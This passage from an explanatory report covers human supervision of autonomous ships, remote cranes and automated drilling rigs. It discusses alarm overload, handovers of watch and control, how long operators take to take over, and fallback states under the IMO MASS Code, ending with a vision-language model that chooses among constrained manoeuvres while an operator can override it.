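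The investigators did not conclude that leaving the system on would have saved the crew. Most of its alarms would have been irrelevant, because the settings suited drilling and the crew was doing other work, such as pulling pipe out. The investigators recommended state-based alarms, where the driller selects the current operation and only the alarms relevant to it are active. A ship could also have separate alarm settings for harbours and the open sea. The operator might forget to change the setting, so the screen should show which one is active and warn the operator if it doesn't fit what the machine is doing.

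Offshore rigs have the same problem. CSB quotes a 2017 industry paper that reported 6,000 to more than 50,000 driller alarms a week, or roughly 36 to 300 an hour. Johnsen and Park note that when the Norwegian petroleum regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, only one installation received no remarks.

### Who has command and who has control

Command is the master's responsibility for the ship, and control is the ability to operate it from a particular place. People in different places can hold them, as when a shore operator steers a ship whose master is on the bridge.

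Under paragraph 14.2.1 of the MASS Code, a ship may have several masters during one voyage, but only one at any given time. Under paragraph 18.2.5, two places should not be able to control the ship at once, and both the remote operations centre and the ship should clearly indicate which place has control. Without that indication, a shore operator and an officer on board might each assume the other is dealing with an approaching ship. Operators should also know which systems they can control from their own desks.

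Ship and shore can also share a watch, provided that the lines of authority are clear. An engineer ashore could usefully take routine machinery alarms at night, so that the engineer on board would be rested and more useful in an emergency. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that alarms interrupted about 63% of night-time rest periods on five ships designed to run with nobody in the engine room.

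A centre needs enough operators for every watch, and under the Code, their duties should keep them attentive. Johnsen and Park advise companies to avoid safety-critical work at night and during shift changes. A centre could also stagger its shifts so that someone who worked the previous hour is always in the room.

### A change of watch

Before taking over a watch, remote operators should have enough time to build situation awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. The Code gives no number of minutes and no checklist. A reasonable checklist for an operator with several ships might look like this:

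| The outgoing operator explains | The incoming operator checks |
|---|---|
| Where each ship is and what it must do in the next hour | The route, and the position against an independent source |
| What is steering each ship, and from where | The control indication at the desk and, by radio, on board |
| Which alarms are silent, off or on unusual settings, and why | The full alarm list and settings, as well as the active alarms |
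| Which sensors or links are unreliable | That pictures are live and delays are within limits |
| What the operator has agreed with other ships or the port | The message log |
| Which ships the desk is covering for a colleague | The list of ships assigned to the desk |

Silent alarms deserve particular attention at a handover because nothing alerts the person taking over to them. At the Oklahoma well, the alarm system stayed off when one driller took over from another. The day driller turned it on for 20 seconds in the morning, then off again, so he evidently knew it was off. A handover rule could have required the two drillers to agree on what they would watch instead, or to call a supervisor.

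At the end of a handover, the incoming operator should describe the situation back to the outgoing one. This tends to expose misunderstandings that could go unnoticed if the incoming operator only listened. The outgoing operator keeps the watch until the incoming one says that he or she has taken it. They should delay the handover if a ship is in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre.

### Passing control between ship and shore

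Suppose a shore operator is steering a ship with two people aboard, and spray on the cameras makes it safer for the bridge to bring the ship into harbour. The master is already on board, so only control has to move. A careful transfer might go as follows:

1. The shore operator calls the bridge, explains the reason and gives the course, speed, nearby traffic, next turn and active alarms.
2. The officer on the bridge compares this with the view outside and the ship's own instruments, then sets the levers to match the current engine and rudder orders, so that the ship doesn't lurch.
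3. The officer asks for control and the operator releases it.
4. The officer says "I have control", the operator repeats it, and both check that their displays name the bridge.
5. The officer makes a small change of speed or heading to confirm that the ship responds. The operator keeps watching until it does.

When control passes from ship to shore, the operator there must also test the link and check that the pictures are clear enough for steering, not just for watching. If the last people aboard are about to leave, command passes too, and the new master needs time to learn the situation before accepting command.

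The link may fail halfway through a handover. If the operator ashore accepts control but no confirmation appears on screen, the operator can't tell whether the ship missed the acceptance or its reply was lost. IMO's conditions for a transfer rule out both double control and no control. To meet them, the ship could keep the only valid record of who has control and obey only the station named there. The bridge would keep control until the ship had recorded the change. A display ashore should show when the ship last confirmed the record, since an old confirmation may be out of date.

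### Drilling crews and crane teams

A driller can't spend ten minutes on a formal handover while a well is flowing, so drilling crews, like crane teams, fix their roles before the work starts. On a rig, the driller controls the well and can close the blowout preventer. The floor crew can see the top of the hole, and the company man represents the oil company on site. A remote support centre may have the same data and more specialists, but it usually advises rather than operating the controls.

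At the Oklahoma well, several people could have noticed the gas. Both drillers missed the rising mud volume or did not respond to it. A drilling engineer could also follow the data but was on an operations call and did not watch it closely while the crew tested new equipment. Across that well and another, the crew had carried out only two of the 27 flow checks that company policy required. Crew members had raised concerns, but the company's procedure for stopping work did not halt the job.

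At 8:35 a.m. a floorhand saw mud flowing from the open hole and told the driller. The driller announced over the intercom that he would close the blowout preventer and got up to walk to the controls, about 1.5 metres from his chair. The well blew out within about a minute. The floorhand's report was quick and correct, but signs of trouble had appeared in the mud volumes many hours earlier. Someone with time to follow the trend, such as an engineer in a support centre, is best placed to catch such a slow change. This works only if the engineer is assigned to do it and has a direct line to the driller and the authority to ask for a flow check. The BP engineer in Houston who spoke by phone with someone on the Deepwater Horizon on the evening of its blowout had the data but had not been given this role.

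A banksman stands where he or she can see the load and directs the crane operator by radio or hand signals. The deck crew attach the load and keep clear. The operator usually follows directions from only one banksman at a time, because conflicting directions could swing the load into somebody, but should obey a call to stop from anyone.

When a crane operator works from a control room, communication with the banksman depends on radio and cameras. If the banksman goes silent or moves out of view, the safe response is normally to stop the lift. Ships can't always follow this rule, because stopping in a busy channel may be more dangerous than carrying on.

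The control room also affects how well a team shares work. ABB's *Moving crane operations to the control room* recommends seating operators close enough to talk but not so close that they disturb each other. It also describes process-plant control rooms where a red light shows colleagues that an operator is handling a critical situation and should not be interrupted. ABB is a supplier, and its paper gives no measurements of how these practices affect safety. Where each operator supervises several machines, the same light could signal the operator at the next desk to take over the other machines.

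## How long it takes to take over

Takeover time is the time from an alert until the operator has understood the situation and acted correctly, which has to happen before the machine does any harm. It may be seconds for an operator who was already watching closely, or many minutes for one who was busy with another ship.

### The time budget

To take over, the operator has to notice the alert, reach the controls, rebuild situation awareness, decide what to do and give the command. The machine then needs time to respond. All of this must happen before the hazard causes harm.

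Each part of a takeover has its own causes of delay. The operator may miss the alert among several others, or may have to walk back from another room. An operator already at the desk may still have to switch the screens and joystick from one ship to another. Rebuilding awareness takes longer if the operator last looked at the ship an hour ago, and acting takes longer if the operator's skills have faded. The time the machine then takes to respond depends mostly on physics. A large ship may need minutes to turn clear of another, while a crane trolley stops within seconds.

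Suppose two ships are 2 nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots. They will meet in 6 minutes. If the operator needs 10 minutes to take over and the ship needs another 3 to complete its manoeuvre, the alert must come at least 13 minutes before the ships would meet, when they are 20 × 13/60, or about 4.3, miles apart. An alert at 2 miles would come 7 minutes too late. The table shows the distance needed for other takeover times, again with 3 minutes for the manoeuvre.

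| Takeover time | Closing at 20 knots | Closing at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.3 miles | 2.0 miles |
| 3 minutes | 2.0 miles | 3.0 miles |
| 10 minutes | 4.3 miles | 6.5 miles |

These distances leave no margin, so a real alert should come earlier. Radar can normally detect a large ship well beyond 4.3 miles. A small boat without AIS is much harder to detect, since at one kilometre a five-metre boat may be only a few pixels long on camera. If it is detected at that distance and the closing speed is 20 knots, the operator has 97 seconds to respond, including the time needed for the manoeuvre.

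### What ships' masters remember

Ship's masters already take over control in a way that resembles a remote operator's takeover. A master spends much of the voyage away from the bridge while a junior officer keeps watch. From the master's point of view, the ship runs itself until the officer calls for help. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues used this similarity to estimate takeover times. They asked 47 masters in an online questionnaire about occasions when they had been called to the bridge.

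On average, the masters said they needed 2.9 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Some gave much longer times, up to 10 minutes in an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine of the 47 gave an emergency time of 5 minutes. A container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

The masters also described particular emergencies. In the most recent one, they needed an average of 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 available. In the most stressful one, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. This suggests that they usually had about five minutes to spare even in very stressful emergencies, but these are averages, and in some cases the officer may have called too late. Masters most often named collision avoidance as the most stressful reason for a call, although they must have dealt with it many times. Wróbel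 and colleagues suspect that this is because officers call late.

A small group of volunteers estimated these times from memory, and people are not good at judging how long something took while they were under stress. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the times include the walk to the bridge. The question included it, but the discussion assumes the answers did not. If the 2.9 minutes do include the walk, an operator sitting at a desk should be somewhat faster.

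Unlike the master, though, the remote operator has no colleague on the bridge who has been watching and can explain the problem. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective. Only 18 rated the bridge's alarms and automatic messages as effective, and 11 rated them as ineffective. An operator who takes over from software has to rely on those alarms and messages, at least at first. Three minutes could therefore be too long or too short an estimate for a control room.

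### The ten-minute estimate

Johnsen and Park give a longer time, writing that in a crisis it can take 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. They based this figure on the EEMUA 191 limit of six high-priority alarms an hour and did not time anyone.

The limit of one alarm every ten minutes in process plants is a limit on workload, which is not quite the same as a takeover time. It has to leave room for the operator's other work, so handling a single alarm may take less than ten minutes. A difficult alarm may take longer. On the Viking Sky, the crew needed about 14 minutes after the blackout just to start adding oil.

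Johnsen and Park take the lower end of the range from US Airways flight 1549, which lost all engine power in 2009 after hitting a flock of birds. The pilots took 2 minutes to decide what to do, then landed on the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park regard 2 minutes as an exceptional minimum, achieved by very experienced pilots with an excellent cockpit. The pilots were also already at the controls and knew at once that something was wrong, so they spent almost none of that time on the early parts of a takeover.

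Their other comparison is with automatic radar plotting aids, which need 1 to 3 minutes to identify a collision risk because they have to follow an echo to calculate its course and speed. That makes the figure a poor measure of how fast people think, but the delay matters when a vessel has only just appeared, since the operator can't judge the risk properly until the radar has worked out where it is going.

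Ten minutes is still a sensible figure for planning because it matches the slowest emergency response in the masters' survey. An alert timed for the average master would leave many slower ones too little time.

### Measurements in a simulator

The most detailed measurements come from an experiment with a much smaller vessel. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) used data from 32 people at NTNU's Shore Control Lab. The data appear to come from the experiment with navigators and gamers that Veitch and colleagues reported, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

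Participants supervised a simulated version of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The ferry could not handle two boats at once, so the participant had to take control before the second one hit it. The researchers allowed either 20 or 60 seconds for this, so the second boat started about 50 or 150 metres from the point of collision.

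With 60 seconds, everyone took over before the collision. With 20 seconds, the result depended on how much the participant was supervising and on whether the system gave an alert:

| Share who took over in time, with 20 seconds available | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, heavier traffic | 75% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only a few trials, and the experiment can't separate the effect of extra ferries from that of heavier traffic. Still, the difference between the best and worst conditions is very large.

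Participants who took control in time did not always do it well. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if the ferry was still more than about 15 metres (the combined length of the ferry and one boat) from both boats. In their statistical model, the probability of an adequate takeover was about 69% when participants had 60 seconds and 20% when they had 20 seconds. In three trials, the ferry collided after the participant had taken control, which the timing of the button press alone would not have shown.

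These times are much shorter than the masters' three minutes because the participants were at the controls, looking at the right screens and expecting something to happen. The ferry was also slow, the canal was narrow, and the participants had only a few possible actions. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeovers last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios.

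Research on automated cars gives a similar figure. According to a review that Saghafian and colleagues cite, drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take control. This isn't a suitable target for ships or cranes, because drivers sit inside the only vehicle they have to think about, can see the road by looking up, and have brakes that work almost immediately.

### Swinging loads and flowing wells

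Comparable measurements for people supervising cranes or drilling rigs are hard to find, but how fast the hazards develop shows roughly how quickly a supervisor would have to take over.

A load hanging on 30 metres of rope takes 11 seconds to swing back and forth. It travels from the middle of its swing to the furthest point in less than 3 seconds, so a person standing there has very little time to move. If a supervisor needed 20 seconds to take over, the load would complete nearly two full swings before they touched the controls. Even a perfect display wouldn't help much, because looking at it would use up the available time.

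A kick usually develops more slowly. Suppose fluid enters a well at 200 litres a minute and the alarm sounds when the well has gained 0.8 m³, the limit in the company policy at the Oklahoma well. The alarm sounds after 4 minutes. If the driller closes the blowout preventer 2 minutes later, the well will have gained 1.2 m³. If takeover lasts 10 minutes, the gain would be 2.8 m³, more than three times the alarm limit, and a gas kick would be flowing faster than at the start.

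The time available to take over shrinks quickly if nobody catches the kick early. In Oklahoma, the driller had about a minute between the floorhand's warning and the blowout. A person supervising several rigs from a distant office would have had no realistic chance of taking over in time after that warning.

A person can set limits in advance for the fastest hazards but can't be the last safeguard against them. A crane supervisor can lower the maximum trolley speed, choose the wind speed at which lifting stops and keep people out of the area beneath the load. Once the load is swinging towards someone, only the machine itself or their distance from the load can protect them.

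The time budget can also help to set such limits. Suppose fog means that a ship's sensors can detect a small boat only 1 kilometre away, and that takeover and manoeuvre take 3 minutes each. The closing speed, including the boat's own speed, must be no more than 1,000 metres in 360 seconds, or about 5.4 knots. That would be impractically slow for many ships, and a ship may steer badly at very low speed. The company would need to keep the ship out of the fog, put somebody in continuous control or let the ship make the first avoiding manoeuvre itself.

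### People who are already in control

The ten-minute figure does not apply to everyone. Porathe argues that no single response time suits all operators, because the time needed depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. An officer on the bridge who has watched another ship approach may be ready to act within seconds, while an operator in a control room who has been busy with a different vessel is more likely to need minutes.

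Porathe argues this without measurements, but the ferry experiment supports the general idea. Every participant took control within 20 seconds when supervising one ferry with an alert, but none did when supervising three ferries in heavier traffic without an alert. Earlier research on automation also found that people stay more aware when they keep more of the control. These findings don't show how many seconds a shore operator would save by steering continuously, because the ferry participants were all supervising when the problem began.

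Already being in control saves an operator the time needed to reach the controls and most of the time needed to rebuild awareness of the situation, but deciding what to do may still be hard. The pilots of flight 1549, for example, were flying the aircraft themselves but still took 2 minutes to choose where to land.

A company can allow for slow takeovers by scheduling them before they are needed. If a ship is due to enter a crowded channel at 14:00, an operator can start following it at 13:45 and take the controls at 13:55. Taking ten minutes does no harm because the ship still has plenty of room. The operator then has to stay with that ship until it is through the channel, so the company loses some of the saving from sharing operators. Planned takeovers also don't help with an unexpected problem in the open sea, when the operator is looking after five other ships.

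### Earlier alerts

The simplest way to give people more time to take over is to alert them sooner. The ferry experiment is a fair test of this, since the 60-second group in effect had 40 seconds more warning than the 20-second group and did much better. It doesn't show whether five more minutes of warning would help a cargo ship's supervisor as much.

Earlier alerts also mean more unnecessary ones. A circle with a radius of 4.3 miles has nearly five times the area of one with a radius of 2 miles, and contains proportionally more ships if traffic is spread evenly. Most of those ships will pass safely without intervention. The software can ignore ships that are moving away, but at longer range it also has to predict further ahead and will be wrong more often. If operators learn to dismiss these alerts, they lose the benefit of the earlier warning.

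Separating the warning from the request to act would help. At 4 or 5 miles, a quiet notice could prompt the operator to look at the ship, and a louder alarm could follow if the risk grew. The operator would then already know something about the situation when the alarm sounded. This design is reasonable, but it adds another message to screens that may already show too many.

### Porathe's recovery display

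Other proposals aim to help operators understand the situation faster. Porathe's "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display" is the emergency screen that would open automatically when a ship sends a request for help. It is meant to show the present situation at a glance, along with the software's interpretation of it and planned response, and to give the operator simple tools for overriding that plan.

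A sketch of the screen shows how this might work when another vessel approaches from the left. An icon shows the other ship as it would look from the bridge, and an orange border means the operator does not have to act. The screen also shows the collision-avoidance rule that applies, the weather and the time left before the ship carries out its own manoeuvre. The operator can accept the plan, click on an alternative course or, as a last resort, steer manually.

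Porathe designed the display for decisions 1 to 10 minutes ahead. The software would be fully responsible for split-second decisions. The ship could also begin its preferred manoeuvre before the operator had answered, so that a slow reply or a broken link would not leave it without a plan. Overruling a plan already under way can also be easier for the operator than inventing one.

The display should save time mainly while the operator is rebuilding awareness and deciding what to do. It would help less if the operator hadn't noticed the alert, and it would not make the ship turn faster. It also has to replace the spoken briefing, which masters found more useful than alarms. In a briefing, an officer can mention that a fishing boat has been behaving oddly for ten minutes, even if the software hasn't recognised this as important.

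Porathe has not tested the display on users. Christensen and colleagues ran the closest practical demonstration, a complete sequence in a harbour in which an alert was followed by a cautious automatic manoeuvre, and then an operator took over with a joystick. The run showed that the parts can work together on one vessel. To measure how much time such a display saves, researchers would need to compare operators with and without it, including in cases where the software gets the problem wrong.

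### Standby operators and drills

A standby operator could reduce the time it takes to notice an alert and reach the controls, but only by staying at a desk and following the ships. An operator waiting in the break room would take about as long to respond as a master in the cabin. The evidence for standby operators is indirect and comes from results that were better with one ferry than with three.

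When one of an operator's ships gets into trouble, it may be better for that operator to keep it and hand the others to the standby operator than to hand over the ship in trouble. The other ships are probably in less urgent situations, and the first operator already knows something about the troubled one, so nobody has to brief a newcomer during an emergency. This advantage is much smaller if the first operator has not looked at that ship for an hour.

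Drills might shorten every part of a takeover that depends on the operator, but general experience does not seem to be enough. Wróbel and colleagues found almost no correlation between masters' experience and the takeover times they reported, and navigators in the ferry experiment were no faster than gamers. Neither study tested people before and after they practised takeovers, so they don't show how much a specific drill would help.

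Drills are useful because they let a company measure its own takeover times. The control room could record when the alert sounded, when the operator acknowledged it, opened the right camera view and gave the first command, and when the ship began to respond. If most of the delay comes before the camera view opens, the company should look at the alarms or the desk layout. If it comes afterwards, clearer information or more practice in making decisions might help more. An observer would also have to judge whether the first command was correct, because a takeover isn't successful if the operator quickly gives the wrong command.

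Such records would help make paragraph 8.7.4 of the IMO's MASS Code more concrete. It says that crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility. The paragraph gives no number of minutes, so a company could call almost any interval ample. But a single number would suit ships badly, because a small ferry in a canal and a tanker in open water have very different hazards and need very different times to manoeuvre.

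Paragraph 8.7.2 adds that the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions without risk to the task. Someone who needs three minutes to understand the situation can meet this condition only if the ship remains safe for that long.

A company could therefore state, for each serious hazard, how early the ship will detect it, how long its operators need to take over and how long the manoeuvre lasts. The authority approving the ship could check those times in unannounced drills, including some with several ships and a poor connection. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (2026), da Luz recommends testing attempted overrides under time pressure during the Code's voluntary period, and suggests that near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than routine voyages. A drill in which the operator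 runs out of time would be especially useful, because it would show how much earlier the alert has to come, or that the company can't rely on a person for that hazard.

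## What the machine does when nobody can act in time

If the operator can't take over before something goes wrong, the machine has to rely on what its designers built in. This usually means entering a predefined fallback state that should stay safe until somebody can take control. An automated stacking crane can generally stop, but many other machines are not safe when they stop.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

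A ship without power drifts, as the Viking Sky did. At 2 knots, it would reach a shoal 2 nautical miles away in an hour. A ship that still has power can hold its position, but it may block a channel by doing so.

An offshore crane can be in danger much sooner. Suppose a load hangs 1 metre above the deck of a supply boat, and waves move the deck 1.5 metres above and below its middle position every 8 seconds. If the crane's brakes lock as the deck passes the middle on its way up, the deck hits the load in just under a second, so it would have been safer to keep hoisting.

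On a drilling rig, stopping the pumps lowers the pressure at the bottom of the well and may let fluid in. The drilling mud also sets into a gel while it stands still. This keeps the broken rock from sinking, but restarting the pumps too fast can cause a pressure surge that cracks the surrounding rock.

The right fallback state therefore depends on what the machine was doing. The table gives some plausible choices.

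| Situation | Possible safe state | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ship in open water | Slow down and hold position with thrusters | Needs power and a correct position; strong wind or current may overcome the thrusters |
| Ship in a narrow channel | Continue slowly to a waiting area | Needs steering and working sensors; other ships may be in the way |
| Ship without propulsion | Drop anchor | Needs fairly shallow water and a seabed that holds the anchor |
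| Stacking crane | Stop with the brakes on | The load keeps swinging for a while |
| Offshore crane with a load just above a boat | Hoist the load clear, then hold it | Needs power and a way to measure the boat's movement |
| Offshore crane with its hook caught on a boat | Let rope run out | The rope is only so long |
| Rig drilling normally | Lift the bit off the bottom and keep the mud circulating | Needs working pumps; wrong response to a kick |
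| Rig with a kick | Stop the pumps and close the blowout preventer | Pressure may build up in the closed well, and the crew still has to remove the gas |

Several of these states depend on equipment that may have just failed. Hoisting is the right response when a crane's load is free but dangerous when its hook is snagged, so the crane also has to detect which is the case.

### One ship, two failures

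Chapter 8 of the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code sets out what should happen as a ship's condition gets worse. Suppose an electric cargo ship is sailing along a coast at 10 knots with nobody aboard and an operator supervising it from shore.

At first the ship is in normal operation, within its operational envelope. The envelope covers the whole ship, including where it may sail, in what weather and traffic, and with what network coverage. Each system on board also has its own operational design domain and should be able to detect when it is outside that domain.

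Salt spray then coats the forward camera, and the software that finds small boats in the video no longer works properly. The detection system has left its design domain, but the ship may still be within its envelope. The designers might have allowed for this fault by letting the ship continue on radar at 6 knots, in daylight and light traffic. The ship would then be in a degraded state under paragraph 8.3.3.

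Ten minutes later the ship loses its link to the shore. The operator can no longer help, and radar alone may miss a kayak, so suppose the envelope excludes this combination of faults. With a clean camera, losing the link might have been just another degraded state. Under section 8.4, the ship should now enter a fallback state, such as holding its position, and avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure or the sea until it can return to normal operation.

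Designers have to work out beforehand which combinations of faults take the ship outside its envelope. This is a lot of work, because ten systems can fail in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Designers can simplify it by defining the envelope by what the ship can still do, such as detect a small boat at 500 metres, instead of listing every set of broken parts.

Under paragraph 8.4.5, the ship should be able to notify remote operators that it is entering a fallback state, but our ship can't because its link is down. The control centre therefore has to treat a loss of contact as an alert, and the operator has to know in advance what the ship will do. The master also has to approve any change to the voyage plan, but a remote master can't do that while the link is down. If the ship might need to divert to a waiting area, the company should get the master's approval before departure.

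Depending on the risk assessment, paragraph 8.4.4 calls for more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time. If a ship's first fallback is to hold position with its thrusters, anchoring is a good second one because it doesn't need them. Holding position in a different place would not be an independent fallback, since wind too strong for the thrusters could make both fail.

If the anchor drags, the ship is outside its envelope and no longer in a working fallback state, and the Code calls this an unsafe state. The company should then activate a contingency plan, which might mean sending a tug, warning nearby ships through the coastguard or putting a crew aboard by boat. Section 8.5, on contingency plans, is a single sentence and does not list what they should contain.

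The Code is not entirely consistent about these terms. Under paragraph 9.6.2, a system that continues at reduced performance is in a "fallback state", but under paragraph 8.3.3, a ship that continues more slowly within its envelope is only in a degraded state. A company and the authority approving its ship should agree on which meaning to use, because entering a fallback state triggers an alert and a predefined response.

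### How long to wait for a lost link

Under Chapter 17 of the Code, the connection should keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the risk assessment determines what further backup it needs. Two mobile subscriptions may not be enough if both providers use the same mast or cable to shore.

When the connection's capacity falls, the most important data should get through first, according to priorities the company has set in advance. A stop command needs far less capacity than video, so it should still arrive when video does not. The connection requirements should also vary by phase of the voyage, since docking needs a faster connection than sailing in open water.

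Under paragraph 17.2.9, the company should monitor the connection's performance and have measures ready for when it degrades or fails, including a fallback state when necessary. The Code does not specify how many seconds without a signal should count as a failure. At 10 knots, a ship covers about 26 metres in 5 seconds and 309 metres in a minute. A short limit gets the ship into its fallback state sooner, but a ship that stops for every brief gap could be a hazard to others. One compromise is to slow down after a few seconds and enter the fallback state only if the signal does not return.

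Restoring the link can be dangerous too. If an operator ordered a turn just before the connection failed, the order might arrive two minutes later, when another vessel is in the way. The ship should discard commands that are too old. Under paragraph 18.2.2, a ship should not enter an unsafe state when a control centre fails or when it recovers.

A company can test much of this by cutting the link in a quiet area with a crew aboard. It should also test slow and intermittent connections, because a link that keeps dropping and returning may be harder for the software to handle than one that fails completely.

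### How remote can a crane be?

In an opinion piece for Port Strategy (2015), Fredrik Johanson of ABB argued that real-time crane control should stay within the terminal. An operator has to be able to stop a crane at any moment, and the command has to arrive fast. Johanson thought this required a network that the terminal fully controlled, with components whose quality it knew. Controlling cranes from further away would have required extending that network or securing a dedicated fibre in a telecom company's cable, and he considered neither feasible at the time. He thought remote monitoring was fine because nothing in it was urgent.

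The article is old and comes from a supplier, and networks have improved since, but even on a faster network a stop command can't get through a broken link. One solution is for the control room to send a continuous "all well" signal and for the crane to go into a safe state when the signal ends, whether because the operator pressed the stop button or because the link failed. This works well for a stacking crane, but a crane working over a moving deck needs a better response than applying its brakes.

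The Norwegian oil company Aker BP plans to control cranes on offshore platforms from Stavanger, which is close to what Johanson ruled out. In an interview published by the crane manufacturer Palfinger (2022), Torbjørn Engedal, the technology chief of the software company Optilift, said that Aker BP had set his company this challenge in late 2017. A critical requirement was that lifting should remain safe when the link was unstable, delayed or disconnected.

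Optilift addresses this by using cameras and AI to build a detailed picture of the crane's surroundings. Since 2014 the company has sold a system that measures how a crane and a vessel move relative to each other, using only instruments on the crane. With these measurements, a crane could in principle lift a load clear of a boat without waiting for a command from Stavanger. Engedal said the main difficulty in hooking cargo automatically in rough conditions was the long distance between the tip of the crane's boom and the boat.

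The partners tested the system on a full-size electric crane in Egersund, on the Norwegian coast, in 2021. They planned to continue the following year with the same crane at Aker BP's Valhall field. Engedal did not report how the crane behaved when the link failed, and a test on land can't fully reproduce a supply boat in heavy seas.

According to Offshore (2023), Aker BP ordered seven cranes from Palfinger in 2022, including five for full remote operation from Stavanger. The first deliveries were due in 2025, and the companies expected to start using remote operation between 2026 and 2028. Aker BP eventually wants cranes to unload equipment onto unmanned platforms by themselves, so that the equipment is ready when workers arrive. If a load got stuck during unloading, nobody would be on the platform to help.

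### Human factors in the crane project

*How to integrate HF (early) in a development project*, a presentation by Aker BP's human factors specialist Håkon Augensen, describes how the project came to consider the operators' needs. The crane specification listed several standards on ergonomics and control design, and identified a risk that operators would trust the technology too much. The new head of research for the cranes asked Augensen for help with the standards, and he explained what they involved. The project then brought in a human factors consultant and an interface designer, and built a mock-up of the control room so people could try out the layout.

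Augensen says the operator moves from "firsthand experience" to "secondhand observation". He also warns of "gamification", presumably meaning that a lift controlled from a screen may start to feel like a game. This would matter most when the picture briefly cuts out and the operator has to decide whether to continue.

The project is developing the cranes, control system, automatic hook, sensors, simulator and control rooms in parallel, so a late change to one part may affect several others. This makes early human factors work valuable. Augensen says the integration has succeeded so far and credits early involvement of users, among other things. That is an insider's assessment, and the presentation has no measurements of how well operators perform.

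Aker BP plans three control rooms in its new Stavanger office, one for Valhall and two for Yggdrasil, a new group of fields. Augensen's timeline runs to 2030 and appears to put remote lifting at the end, later than the 2023 schedule suggested. The upper section of Yggdrasil's Hugin B platform left its construction yard for the field in July 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *Hugin B Platform Topside En Route to North Sea Development* (2026). Installation is under way, but evidence of lifts controlled from Stavanger is still hard to find.

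### Safe Mode Management

Researchers at NORCE have developed Safe Mode Management for when drilling automation can no longer continue. Havtil describes its temporary safe state as an alternative to shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the driller.

*Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), a paper from NORCE, treats the machine's response when nobody can act in time as the last of three layers of protection. The first layer limits the commands that reach the machinery. If the driller or the software commands more flow than the rock can withstand, the pumps deliver only the highest safe flow. The software keeps recalculating this limit as conditions in the well change.

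The second layer detects faults and tries to correct them. For example, if the load on the hook becomes too high while the pipe is moving up, the pipe may be catching on something. The software lowers the pipe until the bit starts to move, then moves the pipe up and down while pumping and rotating it to clear the hole. If the load stays normal, drilling can continue.

If the load is still erratic, the third layer takes over and puts the rig into a safe mode. Failed equipment or lost communication can also trigger this layer. One part of the software tracks the state of the well and the current operation, and another uses this information to choose the response. This is better than a single fixed response because stopping the pumps may be reasonable in one situation and harmful in another.

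NORCE assigns the second and third layers to the rig's own control system so that they react as fast as possible, even if communication fails. This is consistent with Johanson's argument. The software that plans the drilling can run elsewhere, as long as the urgent reactions stay on the rig.

The planning software estimates how long each course of action will take:

expected time = time for the planned actions + sum of (probability of each problem × time to fix it)

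Suppose drilling at full speed would take 10 hours, with a 20% chance of a problem that adds 24 hours. The expected time is 10 + 0.2 × 24 = 14.8 hours. Drilling more slowly might take 12 hours but reduce the chance of the problem to 5%, for an expected 13.2 hours. The software would choose the slower option. Because it measures problems in lost time, it needs separate limits on actions that could endanger people.

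In tests on a virtual rig, the software drilled aggressively in good conditions and more cautiously as they deteriorated. NORCE's *Autonomous drilling* reports that the system later drilled a 500-metre well on a full-scale test rig without human intervention, and DigiWells also describes the demonstration. This is strong evidence that the software can drill, but much weaker evidence about Safe Mode Management, because neither account describes a failure in which the system had to hand control to a driller.

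Eric Cayeux, Rodica Mihai and colleagues set out the technical approach to Safe Mode Management in a paper listed in the conference programme *Drilling Automation*. Their co-authors came from a rig equipment manufacturer and a drilling software company, so the people who would have to build the system into a rig were involved. A convincing test would cause faults without warning, measure how long the well stayed safe, and check whether drillers understood the situation before they took over.

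The safe state is temporary, and it has to last longer than the driller needs to take over. If the pumps have failed, the mud starts to gel, and a pipe left motionless can stick to the wall of the hole.

Kicks need a different response. The 2021 paper excluded managed-pressure drilling and situations where the crew has to regain control of the well. *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control into rig control*, by Atchison and Dunphy, who work for two suppliers, describes a system that detects a kick and closes the well by itself. They tested it with simulators and on a fully equipped test rig. It could save the minutes a driller would need to take over, but it depends on correct readings, which the automatic choke on the Mærsk Gallant did not have.

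Drillers will also need help to understand what the automation has done. Cayeux, Macpherson and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling Systems Automation*, note that automated advice can reduce drillers' situation awareness, and argue that systems that react to incidents must support the driller. A message such as "bit lifted, pumps at half rate, hook load erratic for two minutes" would help the driller much more than "automation off".

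### Choosing a manoeuvre from a picture

Most fallback states follow rules that engineers wrote beforehand. The vision-language system built by Christensen and colleagues, which can recognise a diver's flag, instead chooses a short manoeuvre to suit the scene. They point out that a ship can't always stop while it waits for an operator, and that stopping may increase the risk, for example if the ship holds its position beside a burning boat.

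The researchers gave the model only a small set of options. After an alert, ordinary software marks the water in a single camera picture, draws at most 15 straight paths that keep clear of everything else, numbers them, and adds the option of holding position. The model picks one number and gives a brief reason. The vessel holds its position if the model chooses that option, takes too long or gives an invalid answer. Otherwise, the vessel follows the chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

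The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The joystick has at least half its full effect from the first movement, and its effect increases until the operator has full manual control. If the signal fails during the switch to manual control, the vessel returns to automatic control.

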